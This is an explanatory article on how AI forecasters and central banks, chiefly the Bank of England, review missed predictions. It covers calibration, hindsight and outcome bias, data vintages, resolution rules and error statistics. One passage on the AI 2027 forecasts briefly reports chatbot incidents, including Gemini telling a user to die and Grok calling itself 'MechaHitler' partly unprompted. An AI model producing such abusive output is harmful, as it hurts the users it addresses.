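# How AI labs and forecasters should review missed predictions

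## Forecasts, misses and reviews

A forecast review is a written comparison of past forecasts with what happened, made to find the causes of errors and decide what to change. Central banks have published such reviews for decades. They set interest rates partly on where they expect inflation to be in two or three years, so they have a practical reason to find out why their forecasts fail. Governments and companies also act on forecasts of the abilities and risks of artificial intelligence (AI) before the outcomes are known. These forecasts are often wrong, and few of the people who make them have a settled way of learning from the errors.

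The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) says that "not all errors imply problems with the forecast process". Its example is 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up gas prices, and British inflation with them, after the Bank had made its forecasts. In the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review*, the economists David Hendry and John Muellbauer are much harsher about the Bank, whose models they consider badly built, but they accept that no one can forecast unpredictable events. They want a record of past errors to distinguish large unforeseeable events, poor first estimates in the official data, flawed models and mistaken judgement, of which only the last two are the forecaster's own doing.

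### The terms of a review

A point forecast is a single number. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, reports a median forecast of $16 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The outturn, or measured result, was $30.4 billion. The forecast error is the outturn minus the forecast, which here is plus $14.4 billion. A positive error means the forecast was too low. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests AI systems on repairing faults in real software, the median forecast was 88% and the outturn was 80.9%, an error of minus 7.1 percentage points.

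A probability forecast gives the chance of an event, or spreads chances over a range of values. The median respondent to the same survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during the year. OpenAI did raise it, but that one case is not enough to tell whether 30% was a poor forecast, since events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten.

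Many forecasts are also conditional on assumptions about the future paths of certain inputs, called conditioning assumptions. The Bank of England takes the future paths of its own interest rate, energy prices and the exchange rate from financial markets, and assumes that the government will do what it has announced. If gas prices then double, the inflation forecast will be wrong even if the Bank understands how gas prices affect inflation. Forecasts about AI make similar assumptions, such as that investment will continue and that no new law will interrupt training, but forecasters often leave them unstated.

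A miss is an error, or a run of errors, larger than the forecaster's stated uncertainty implied. If a point forecast has no range around it, we can measure its error but can't tell whether it was a miss. Even a figure that looks as enormous as the $14.4 billion counts as a miss for a given respondent only if that person's stated uncertainty made it unlikely.

### Why one surprise says little

Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 20 independent events. On average, two will happen. The probability that exactly *k* happen is C(20, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(20−*k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* events out of 20. The probability is about 12% for none, 27% for one, 29% for two, 19%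 for three, 9% for four and 4% for five or more.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 independent events a 10% chance. If those probabilities are right, there is an 88% chance that at least one event happens, so a critic who looks only for embarrassments will usually find one. Five or more events happening is stronger evidence that the forecaster's probabilities were too low. The chance of that is about 4% if each event's true probability is 10% and about 59% if it is 25%, so it is over thirteen times as likely in the second case. A single named event is only two and a half times as likely.

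Even dozens of resolved questions may be too few to judge forecasters' calibration. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, examined its record on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. The community's average Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), was 0.207. A perfect score is zero, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. In a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, the community still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the data could not establish whether the forecasters were well or poorly calibrated.

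That simulation treated the questions as independent, but questions about AI usually are not. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI progress is fast, in which case each of the 20 events has a 30% chance of happening, and that otherwise each has a 5% chance. The average is still 10%, so the forecaster is as well calibrated as before, but the chance of five or more events happening rises from 4% to about 15%. Seeing five or more is therefore much weaker evidence of a fault in the forecasts.

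Scores on AI benchmarks (standard tests of what a system can do) probably move together. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a statistical analysis of scores on many benchmarks, found that a single underlying dimension accounts for 79.4% of the variation. Separately, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and its own index of general capability, though some of that correlation is automatic because the index uses those benchmarks as inputs. Both results describe how scores vary across models, not how forecast errors vary across questions. But if one general ability raises most scores, a forecaster who underestimates its growth will guess too low on most of the questions.

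A 2022 forecasting tournament shows how much a review of several misses depends on whether the events were linked. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters (people with a record of unusual accuracy in earlier contests) gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI later reached on three benchmarks, and 2.3% to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. All four happened. If the events were independent, the chance of all four was about 3 in 100,000. If they were as closely linked as they could be, it was 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one. That is about 700 times as large, but still low enough to count against the superforecasters' picture of AI progress.

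Choosing which forecasts to review based on their outcomes can also lead to wrong conclusions. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster, who made the best use of the available information, with an "extremist", who always added a large fixed amount to the ideal forecast. Across all outcomes, the ideal forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67, against 6.96 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist did better, with 1.61 against 2.12. Evaluating forecasts only after a catastrophe therefore rewards forecasters who always predict one. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what the forecaster predicted and looking at the average outcome in each group. For AI, this means checking, for example, all the forecasts that gave an event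 a probability of around 10%, including those where the event didn't happen.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Reviewers already know how things turned out, and this distorts their judgement in two ways. One is hindsight bias, the tendency, after learning that an event happened, to see it as more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975, in a paper later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). His subjects, mostly students, read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four received a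 false report.

In all 24 comparisons across the versions of the experiment, people who had been told an outcome rated it more likely than people who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. People told no outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, which never happened, the figures were 21.3% among people told no outcome and 38.4% among those told that the Gurkhas had won. Being told an outcome also changed which facts seemed important. People told of a British victory gave much more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after early defeats than people told of a Gurkha victory did.

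Fischhoff then asked a new group to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. The gap shrank only slightly, to 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when he asked others to guess the answers of students who had not been told the outcome. In a further study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to recall predictions they had made before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. For events they believed had occurred, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

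Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's famous paper have had mixed results. A catalogue of them, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Fischhoff's subjects were also not professional forecasters looking back on their own work. Still, guarding against hindsight bias has little downside for a reviewer, while ignoring it could do much more harm. Reviewers may blame forecasters for missing what nobody could have foreseen. Fischhoff worried more that people who no longer find the past surprising will see no reason to change the ideas that failed to predict it. For example, a reviewer who thinks the rise in AI scores was always obvious will not ask what the forecasting model lacked.

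Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision's quality by its result, even when the odds are known. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions to rate from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Hindsight bias cannot easily explain the difference, because the students knew that the risk was 8% either way. Across all matched cases, the average gap was 0.70 points.

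The finding came from only twenty students, but it has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found a larger effect. The effect appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

Outcomes can be informative, as Baron and Hershey point out. If an evaluator does not know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, and a series of results can correct beliefs about the odds. A reviewer of forecasts therefore relies most on the outcome when the forecaster left no account of the reasoning. Outcome bias also protects lucky forecasts, because people rarely investigate a careless extrapolation that turns out to be right.

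### Central banks, AI forecasters and AI companies

Central banks forecast the same few quantities repeatedly. The Bank of England publishes forecasts four times a year, and its 2026 evaluation covers inflation, output growth, wage growth and unemployment from 2015 to 2025. AI forecasters, in research groups or on public platforms, predict benchmark scores, revenues and dates, and they mostly ask each question only once or a few times. AI companies have the narrower task of predicting when a model will reach a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which several of them have said they will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's 2023 framework for catastrophic risks listed forecasting those risks among its aims.

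The Bank has more observations to review than the AI forecasters do. From February 2015 to August 2025 it made 43 rounds of forecasts for each variable. That count slightly overstates its advantage, since three-year forecasts made in successive quarters cover nearly the same period, and a decade holds only about three separate three-year spans. But the AI Digest survey had 11 questions for the whole of 2025, and only 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had known answers when the institute reported on it.

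Definitions are also steadier in economics. Statisticians revise their figures for output, sometimes by a lot, but they usually keep measuring it. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category in April, so the question was never resolved. The next round, announced in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, asks about uplift (how much faster or better people work with AI help than without it), which the 2025 survey did not cover. Such changes may well improve the questions, but they leave no series of errors to compare from year to year.

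Incentives also differ, though the differences are harder to measure. The Bank publishes on a fixed timetable and cannot quietly skip a bad quarter. Independent AI forecasters choose what to predict and when, and one bold prediction that comes true can make their reputation. An AI company that forecasts its next model will cross a threshold may have to add expensive safeguards or delay the product, so it has a motive to expect the crossing later. Outsiders can make mistakes when they try to allow for such motives. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected a top score of 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, but the actual top score was 82%. Epoch AI suspects their forecast was too low partly because they believed companies would avoid reporting high scores.

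Warnings are also hard to review, for central banks as well as AI labs, because people may act on them and prevent the problem. Hendry and Muellbauer note that a forecast can succeed even if the problem it predicts never arrives, because a policy agency wants its forecasts to be useful as well as accurate. If an AI company predicts that criminals will misuse a model, adds safeguards and then sees no misuse, it cannot conclude that the prediction was wrong.

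The typical size of past errors is a poor guide to future ones when the quantity being forecast is changing quickly. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, the combined annualised revenue of the three companies grew from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, and the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6%.

AI forecasters can adopt central banks' vocabulary, their practice of separating the causes of errors, and their habit of judging a forecast only on the information available at the time. They mostly cannot use statistical tests that need a long run of errors on one stable variable, so they have to learn more from each error. Epoch AI tried this with the revenue forecast, reading respondents' 33 explanations to see whether they had mistaken annualised revenue for the year's total. Nine explanations clearly referred to the right quantity, two clearly referred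 to the wrong one, and the other 22 were too vague to tell.

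## Recording a forecast so that it can be reviewed

Nobody can now tell what those 22 respondents meant by revenue. Asking them would not help much, since Fischhoff and Beyth found that people misremember their own predictions once they know the result. A reviewer therefore depends on what forecasters recorded before anyone knew the outcome: the number or distribution, the date, the data vintage (the version that existed on that date), the conditioning assumptions, the reasoning, the model code, and the resolution rule (how to judge the forecast).

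### The number and its date

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from unreliable assistants to superhuman ability by the end of 2027. The group's later *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* uses old posts and forecasting sites to try to reconstruct how its authors' forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had changed since 2018. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For 2018, the only evidence of the view of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, is a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. From this the group guesses that his median, the date by which he would have given a 50% chance, was about 2070. His November 2020 figure comes from a forecast of a "point of no return", and his November 2023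 figure from a forecast of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, neither of which is quite the same as AGI.

Where a post gave only a year, the reconstruction uses the middle of that year. The possible six-month error hardly matters for a forecast of 2070, but it does matter when the forecast date is two years away. The reconstruction is precise enough to show that Kokotajlo's median fell by decades between 2018 and 2022, but not to support comparisons as fine as 2027 versus 2028.

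A date alone also doesn't show whether it is the forecaster's median or most likely year. In early 2026, several newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* forecast had moved later. Some compared the original most likely year, 2027, with a new median, or with the date a new model gives when every parameter is set to its median. If a distribution has a long tail of late dates, its most likely year comes before its median, so this comparison shows a delay even when nobody has changed their mind. Kokotajlo's median did move, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but by less than the headlines implied. Kokotajlo and his coauthors admit that they had not reported their old medians prominently.

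The AI Futures Project also published a graph that contained an error and did not match its own model. The graph showed the coding time horizon, which is the length of programming task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures these horizons. According to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the horizon at 80% success grew at 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a path implied by the group's April 2025 model. The same progress therefore makes the forecast look either much too fast or almost exactly right, depending on which version reviewers use.

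The authors had drawn the curve with a simplified formula, which they tuned to reach the scenario's coding milestone at about the right date, and one of them later explained from memory how they had made it. If they had stored the model's output in a file next to the graph, anyone could have found the discrepancy by plotting both. The figure of 1.04 tests the scenario's speed and not the model's median forecast, because the authors took the path behind it from the model runs in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the scenario.

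### Vintages of forecasts and data

The Bank of England has the most thorough published system for storing forecasts. Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from forecast errors*, describe the software behind the Bank's 2026 evaluation, whose basic dataset holds about two million records. Each value belongs to a quarter, *t*, and to a vintage, *v*, the quarter in which the Bank published it. If *v* is no later than *t*, the value is a forecast. If *v* is later than *t*, it is an outturn. The Bank's forecasts of consumer price inflation in the last quarter of 2022 show why the vintage matters:

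| Forecast published | Forecast (%) | Outturn (%) | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 3.4 | 10.8 | +7.4 |
| February 2022 | 5.8 | 10.8 | +5.0 |
| May 2022 | 10.2 | 10.8 | +0.6 |
| August 2022 | 13.1 | 10.8 | −2.3 |
| November 2022 | 10.9 | 10.8 | −0.1 |

Without the dates, a critic could accuse the Bank of badly underestimating inflation or of exaggerating it, and quote a genuine forecast either way.

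Outturns have vintages as well, because statisticians revise their figures. Abiry and colleagues define the error of a forecast made *h* quarters ahead as

error = *y*(*t* | *t* + 1 + *k*) − *ŷ*(*t* | *t* − *h*),

where *y* is the outturn, *ŷ* is the forecast, and the quarter after each bar is the vintage. The first official figure appears one quarter after the period it describes, and *k* is the number of further quarters the reviewer waits. The Bank sets *k* to 12, so it judges forecasts against figures published three years after the first release. By then the statistics office has at least twice reconciled its three separate measures of GDP, which it builds from production, income and spending. Waiting longer would give more settled figures, but with a greater risk that statisticians had changed their definitions since the forecast. For recent quarters the Bank uses the latest figures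 it has, so those errors may still change.

How accurate the Bank appears depends on *k*, which determines the release of the GDP figures its forecasts are compared with. Abiry and colleagues took four-quarter averages of the errors in the Bank's estimates of current-quarter GDP growth. When measured against the first official figures, these average errors exceeded one percentage point only during the pandemic. When measured against later figures, they also exceeded it in several other periods, notably after the 2008 financial crisis. First releases show whether the Bank could predict what statisticians would publish. Later figures are a better guide to whether it understood the economy, but staff could not have seen them when they made the forecast.

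The same care applies to benchmark forecasts, which are used to judge a forecaster's record. The Bank compares its record with four models. One repeats the last observed value, one extrapolates from a variable's own recent past, and one uses statistical relationships among 20 variables. The fourth is COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model, run without human adjustments. For every forecast date from 2015 to 2025, staff re-estimate the models using only the data that existed then, because a model given today's revised figures would have an unfair advantage.

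Running a model on old data does not remove all hindsight, however. The COMPASS benchmark uses the latest version of the model, which has an improved treatment of energy because energy prices had driven so much of the recent inflation, so nobody could have run it in 2021. A stricter comparison would use the version that existed at each date, which is possible only if someone kept the code.

AI forecasters face revisions too. METR has updated the set of tasks behind its time horizons, and the AI Futures Project had to adjust for the change before it could compare the new measurements with its 2025 forecast. Starting figures can also be wrong. The AI Digest survey, for example, gave respondents an outdated one. The *AI 2027* scenario included estimates of uplift in AI software research. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that uplift was lower than in the scenario, mainly because it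 had lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025. Its new estimates for the end of 2025 were close to its original ones for the start of the scenario. A reviewer without the original starting estimate would blame slow progress during 2025 for an error that was mostly in that estimate.

### Conditioning assumptions

The Bank of England's inflation forecast assumes that its own interest rate, Bank Rate, will follow the path investors expect. If the forecast shows inflation staying above the 2% target, the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the rate, has a reason to raise it further than investors expect. If the Committee does so, inflation should come in below the forecast, so the forecast will have been wrong even though it helped the Committee set the rate.

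For the same reason, the forecast isn't necessarily the Committee's best guess. Members may think that investors are mistaken about interest rates, energy prices or the exchange rate, but the published forecast will still follow the market. The assumptions can even contradict each other. Abiry and colleagues give the example of investors who expect higher interest rates because they expect the government to spend more. The Bank's forecast would include the higher rates, which slow growth, but leave out the spending until the government announced it. The resulting error would be predictable, and reviewers could learn little from it about the quality of the Bank's models.

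A chart presented with the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) in February describes the inflation projection in its title as "conditional on market-implied path for Bank Rate". Labels like this matter because the Bank's assumptions change. Before August 2004 its main forecasts assumed a constant Bank Rate. Until August 2019 it took oil and gas prices from futures markets, then assumed they would stay where they were, and in November 2022 returned to futures markets. A reviewer who did not know about these changes could mistake a change of assumption for a change in forecasting skill.

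The supporting documents for *AI 2027* implied that its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, such as government intervention. In 2026 its forecasters discovered that they had never agreed on this. They had not thought much about it, and some had been assuming that no slowdown would happen. The difference matters because a forecaster who allows for a fair chance of regulation and still gives a median of 2030 must expect faster technical progress than one who gives 2030 and assumes no regulation. The forecasters decided that all their forecasts from then on would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and they edited the documents to match, but it is still unclear what each of them meant by the earlier dates.

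They consider a forecast on this condition more informative than one that also guesses how likely various slowdowns are. It does separate a technical question from a political one, but it is harder to review than the Bank's forecast. Investors trade on future interest rates every day, so the Bank can look up the path it assumed and compare it with what happened. Nobody publishes the technically feasible pace of AI, so if a government restricts training or a company delays a model, a reviewer will have to estimate when the milestone would otherwise have arrived. That will give a forecaster whose date has passed an excuse. Forecasters could limit the problem by writing down what would count as a slowdown and giving a second, unconditional date.

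### Resolution rules

The Bank's three-year wait is a resolution rule for a quantity with an agreed definition, but forecasts about AI often concern events with no official definition. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 AI systems in real use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. A footnote excluded behaviour that users had encouraged. Then, in July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The authors found that users had prompted some of this behaviour and that Grok had produced some of it unprompted. They could not decide whether the incident counted against their prediction, because the footnote did not cover such mixed cases.

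A rule for judging forecasts is most useful when forecasters dislike its result. The same authors had predicted how prominent AI would become as a public issue, which they measured with a single survey. By 2026 the survey showed no increase, but AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier, and they wondered whether the survey was a poor measure. One reader replied that their impression came from people unusually interested in AI. The authors agreed that, without other evidence, outsiders should trust the survey over the authors' impressions, and they reported the forecast as their biggest error. A better measure may well exist, but forecasters who can choose the measure after seeing the result will rarely find themselves wrong.

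A rule also needs to cover what happens if the measurement stops, as it did when OpenAI dropped the persuasion category that the AI Digest survey had asked about.

### Reasoning and code

Eli Lifland, another *AI 2027* author, had a median of 2050 for AGI in July 2022 and of 2038 in January 2024. He writes about this twelve-year change in the AI Futures Project's history, "I forget exactly why I updated". He suggests that the cause was probably faster progress than he had expected, such as GPT-4. He gives two reasons for moving his median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025: corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. A reviewer can ask whether those were good reasons and whether they justified a two-year change. A reviewer can't do this for the twelve-year change, even if it turns out to have been correct, because Lifland no longer knows exactly why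 he made it.

The Bank has a similar gap. It has good records of its numbers from more than thirty years of quarterly forecasts, but weaker records of why it changed them. Its staff and Committee use judgement to adjust the output of their models, either to include information the models lack or to correct for known weaknesses. In 2023 and 2024, for example, the Committee made its forecasts of wages and inflation more persistent, which reduced the errors. Comparing published forecasts with an unadjusted run of COMPASS shows the combined effect of the judgements and the Bank's other models, but not which adjustments helped. Abiry and colleagues write that the Bank intends to record and evaluate its judgements more systematically.

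The Bank has published its evaluation code as a Python package. Outsiders can use it to reproduce the Bank's statistical tests or run the same tests on their own forecasts. The package does not include the Bank's analysis of what caused particular errors, so outsiders can check the size of the errors more easily than the explanations for them.

Publishing the forecasting model itself lets outsiders find more serious errors. The *AI 2027* model was only about 300 lines of code, and two outside critics, Peter Johnson and a physicist who writes as titotal, found bugs and other weaknesses in it. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing them all moved one version's median date for a superhuman coder, with Lifland's parameters, from August 2027 to November 2029. If the group had published only its dates, that error of more than two years would probably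 have stayed hidden until the dates passed, and a reviewer might then have blamed the miss on slow AI progress.

### Measured and remembered outturns

Even a complete record of a forecast is no use if the recorded outcome is wrong. The accounts of the people involved may be unreliable, which matters especially for uplift because no official body measures it. METR tested how reliable such accounts are in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large, mature software projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks from their work and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done with AI tools allowed or without them. When AI was allowed, the programmers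 mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, logged their time after each task and earned $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

The programmers predicted that access to AI would cut their average time per task by 24%. Experts in economics predicted a 39% cut, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%. In the study, tasks took 19% longer on average when programmers could use AI. Afterward, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

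The programmers were reasonably good at estimating how long individual tasks would take. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, and also improved the measurement of AI's effect. In the raw data, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the programmers' estimates showed that the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder. Adjusting for this reduced the figure to 19%. The researchers could make the adjustment only because they had collected the estimates before assigning the tasks.

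The slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and it applies to experienced programmers working on code they knew very well with the tools of early 2025. It is much more certain that the programmers misjudged AI's effect, because even at the bottom of that interval AI made them slightly slower, while they remembered being much faster. The measured times were also self-reported, but the programmers logged them task by task, with screen recordings as a check, and didn't have to imagine how long the same work would have taken without AI. A forecaster who had predicted a 20% saving and checked it by asking the participants would have wrongly recorded the forecast as exactly right.

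The slowdown is no longer a good guide to AI's effect. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers even these figures unreliable, because the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were missing. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long any one task had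 taken.

METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than it measured, but the experiment can't show by how much. The missing programmers expected large gains, but the first trial gives reason to doubt such expectations. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data with assumptions chosen to favour a large effect and estimates a speed-up of 20%, compared with about 6% in METR's data overall.

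Other evidence from 2026 suggests bigger gains but relies on weaker measurements. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR's Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Becker and colleagues had fixed the tasks in advance instead of counting lines, because AI can produce longer code that does nothing more.

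METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI multiplied the value of their work. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, looking back, and 2 times for March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower answers than any other group. The respondents' median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether their later reports match their forecast, but not whether either is right. Testing the forecast would take a measurement that doesn't rely on their impressions. The obvious experiment is to compare work done with and without AI, but this is becoming harder as more programmers refuse to work without it.

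## Measuring the size and pattern of errors

### The size of a typical error

Once forecasts and outturns are on record, a reviewer can measure how far apart they usually are. The standard measure is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. For *N* forecast errors ε₁, ε₂, …, ε*N*,

RMSE = √[(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε*N*²) / *N*].

Squaring gives large errors extra weight, and the square root puts the result back in the units of the forecast. A common alternative, the mean absolute error, averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them.

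Between November 2021 and November 2022, the Bank of England published five forecasts of inflation one year ahead. The errors, calculated from the forecasts and outcomes that Abiry and colleagues list, were +7.4, +5.1, +1.7, −2.8 and −1.0 percentage points. Their mean absolute error is 3.6 points and their RMSE is 4.3. The first error accounts for 59% of the sum of squared errors, and without it the RMSE would be about 3.1. RMSE therefore suits a forecaster for whom one error of eight points does more harm than four errors of two points, while mean absolute error is the better measure for someone who considers these equally bad.

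The Bank of England's 2026 evaluation gives these figures for its one-year forecasts, in percentage points:

| Quantity | RMSE, 2015–19 | RMSE, 2022–25 | Average error, 2015–19 | Average error, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.6 | 3.7 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| GDP growth | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Wage growth | 0.9 | 3.1 | −0.5 | +2.7 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Neither period in the table includes the worst of the pandemic. Over the whole of 2015–25, the RMSE of the one-year GDP forecasts was 5.1 points, more than three times the figure for either period.

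### Comparison with rival forecasts

The rise from 0.6 to 3.7 could mean that the Bank became worse at forecasting inflation, or that inflation became harder to forecast. On average, a forecaster's squared error is

σ² + *d*²,

where σ² is the part of the outcome's variation that nobody could have predicted from the information available, and *d* is the gap between the forecast and the best one that this information allowed. A war raises σ² for everyone, while a bad model raises *d*² only for the forecasters who use it. The RMSE mixes the two. But a rival who forecasts the same quantity on the same date faces the same σ², so comparing the two forecasters can help to separate a harder world from a worse forecaster. The Bank makes the comparison with

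relative RMSE = rival's RMSE / Bank's RMSE.

A figure above 1 means that the Bank was more accurate. For forecasts one year ahead over 2015–25, the results were:

| Quantity | Extrapolation from its own past | 20-variable model | COMPASS | Outside forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| GDP growth | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | – |
| Unemployment rate | 0.8 | – | – | 1.1 |

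No rival model did better than the Bank overall, and the rivals also became less accurate after 2020. The Bank concludes that much of the increase in its own errors came from a more volatile economy. A rival did better most clearly on unemployment, where simple extrapolation had errors a fifth smaller than the Bank's one year ahead and about 70% smaller for the current quarter. The Bank attributes part of this gap to the government, which kept changing the end date of its pandemic job-support scheme after the forecasts had taken that date as given. COMPASS also did slightly better than the Bank on inflation two and three years ahead, with a relative RMSE of 0.9.

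In *Forecasting for monetary policy*, an external study, Coroneo (2025) also found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of common statistical models and about as accurate as those of professional forecasters. Matching a simple model is only weak evidence of poor forecasting. Economic relationships change, and a complicated model has more parameters to estimate wrongly, so few methods beat naive forecasts consistently over long periods.

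The ratio can still mislead, because it moves toward 1 when outcomes become harder to predict. Suppose the Bank makes the best possible forecasts and a rival's are always off by a further 0.5 points. If σ is 0.5, the relative RMSE is √(0.25 + 0.25) / 0.5, or 1.41. If σ rises to 3.5, it is only 1.01, although the rival's extra error hasn't changed. A ratio near 1 over a decade that includes 2022 therefore rules out a large difference in skill but not a modest one.

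The difference between the two mean squared errors doesn't shrink in this way, but stays at 0.25 in both cases. The Diebold–Mariano test, which the Bank uses to check whether one forecaster is really more accurate, is based on this difference. It subtracts one forecaster's squared error from the other's for each date, then determines whether the average of these differences is too far from zero to be due to chance. In turbulent periods the differences vary so much from one date to the next that the test may miss a real difference in skill.

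Rival forecasts may also be based on different information. The 20-variable model's RMSE for current-quarter inflation was 5.6 times the Bank's, but Bank staff use recent monthly data that the model lacks. The ratio is therefore better evidence of unequal access to data than of who understands inflation better.

### Bias

Errors that mostly point the same way suggest a fault that the forecaster could correct. The simplest test, which economists associate with Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz's work of 1969, regresses the errors on a constant:

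ε*t* = β + *u*t,

where *u*t is random variation around zero. The estimate of β is just the average error. Dividing it by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance, gives a *t*-statistic. As a rough guide, in a large sample a value beyond 2 in either direction is unlikely if the forecasts are unbiased.

The five inflation errors from 2021 and 2022 average +2.1 points, with a standard error of 1.9 even if they are independent. The *t*-statistic is only 1.1, which is weak evidence of bias.

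The average error also shows how much of the RMSE comes from bias, because the squared RMSE equals the squared average error plus the variance of the errors around that average. For wage growth in 2022–25, the average error of 2.7 accounts for about three-quarters of the squared RMSE, while for inflation the average error of 1.9 accounts for only about a quarter. The Bank's wage forecasts were repeatedly too low, whereas its inflation forecasts were far too low at first and then sometimes too high. Adding a constant to every forecast would have helped much more with wages than with inflation.

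The Bank can know which constant to add only if the bias lasts. The wage forecasts were too high by 0.5 points on average in 2015–19, so a correction based on those years would have made the later forecasts, which were too low, even worse. Abiry and colleagues looked for changes in bias by calculating the average error over every run of 16 quarters. Testing many overlapping runs makes a false alarm more likely, so they used a stricter standard than for a single test. By this standard, the wage forecasts one and two years ahead were significantly too high before the pandemic and significantly too low after it. These biases partly cancel out over the whole decade. The unemployment forecasts, by contrast, were too high on average in both periods.

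To study recent errors more closely, the Bank used forecasts published from August 2021 onward. This gave it 13 errors for inflation forecasts one year ahead and only five for forecasts three years ahead. These errors provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the forecasts overlap. The five three-year forecasts were published between August 2021 and August 2022, so they all covered the two years from August 2022 to August 2024. One surprise in those two years could push all five errors in the same direction.

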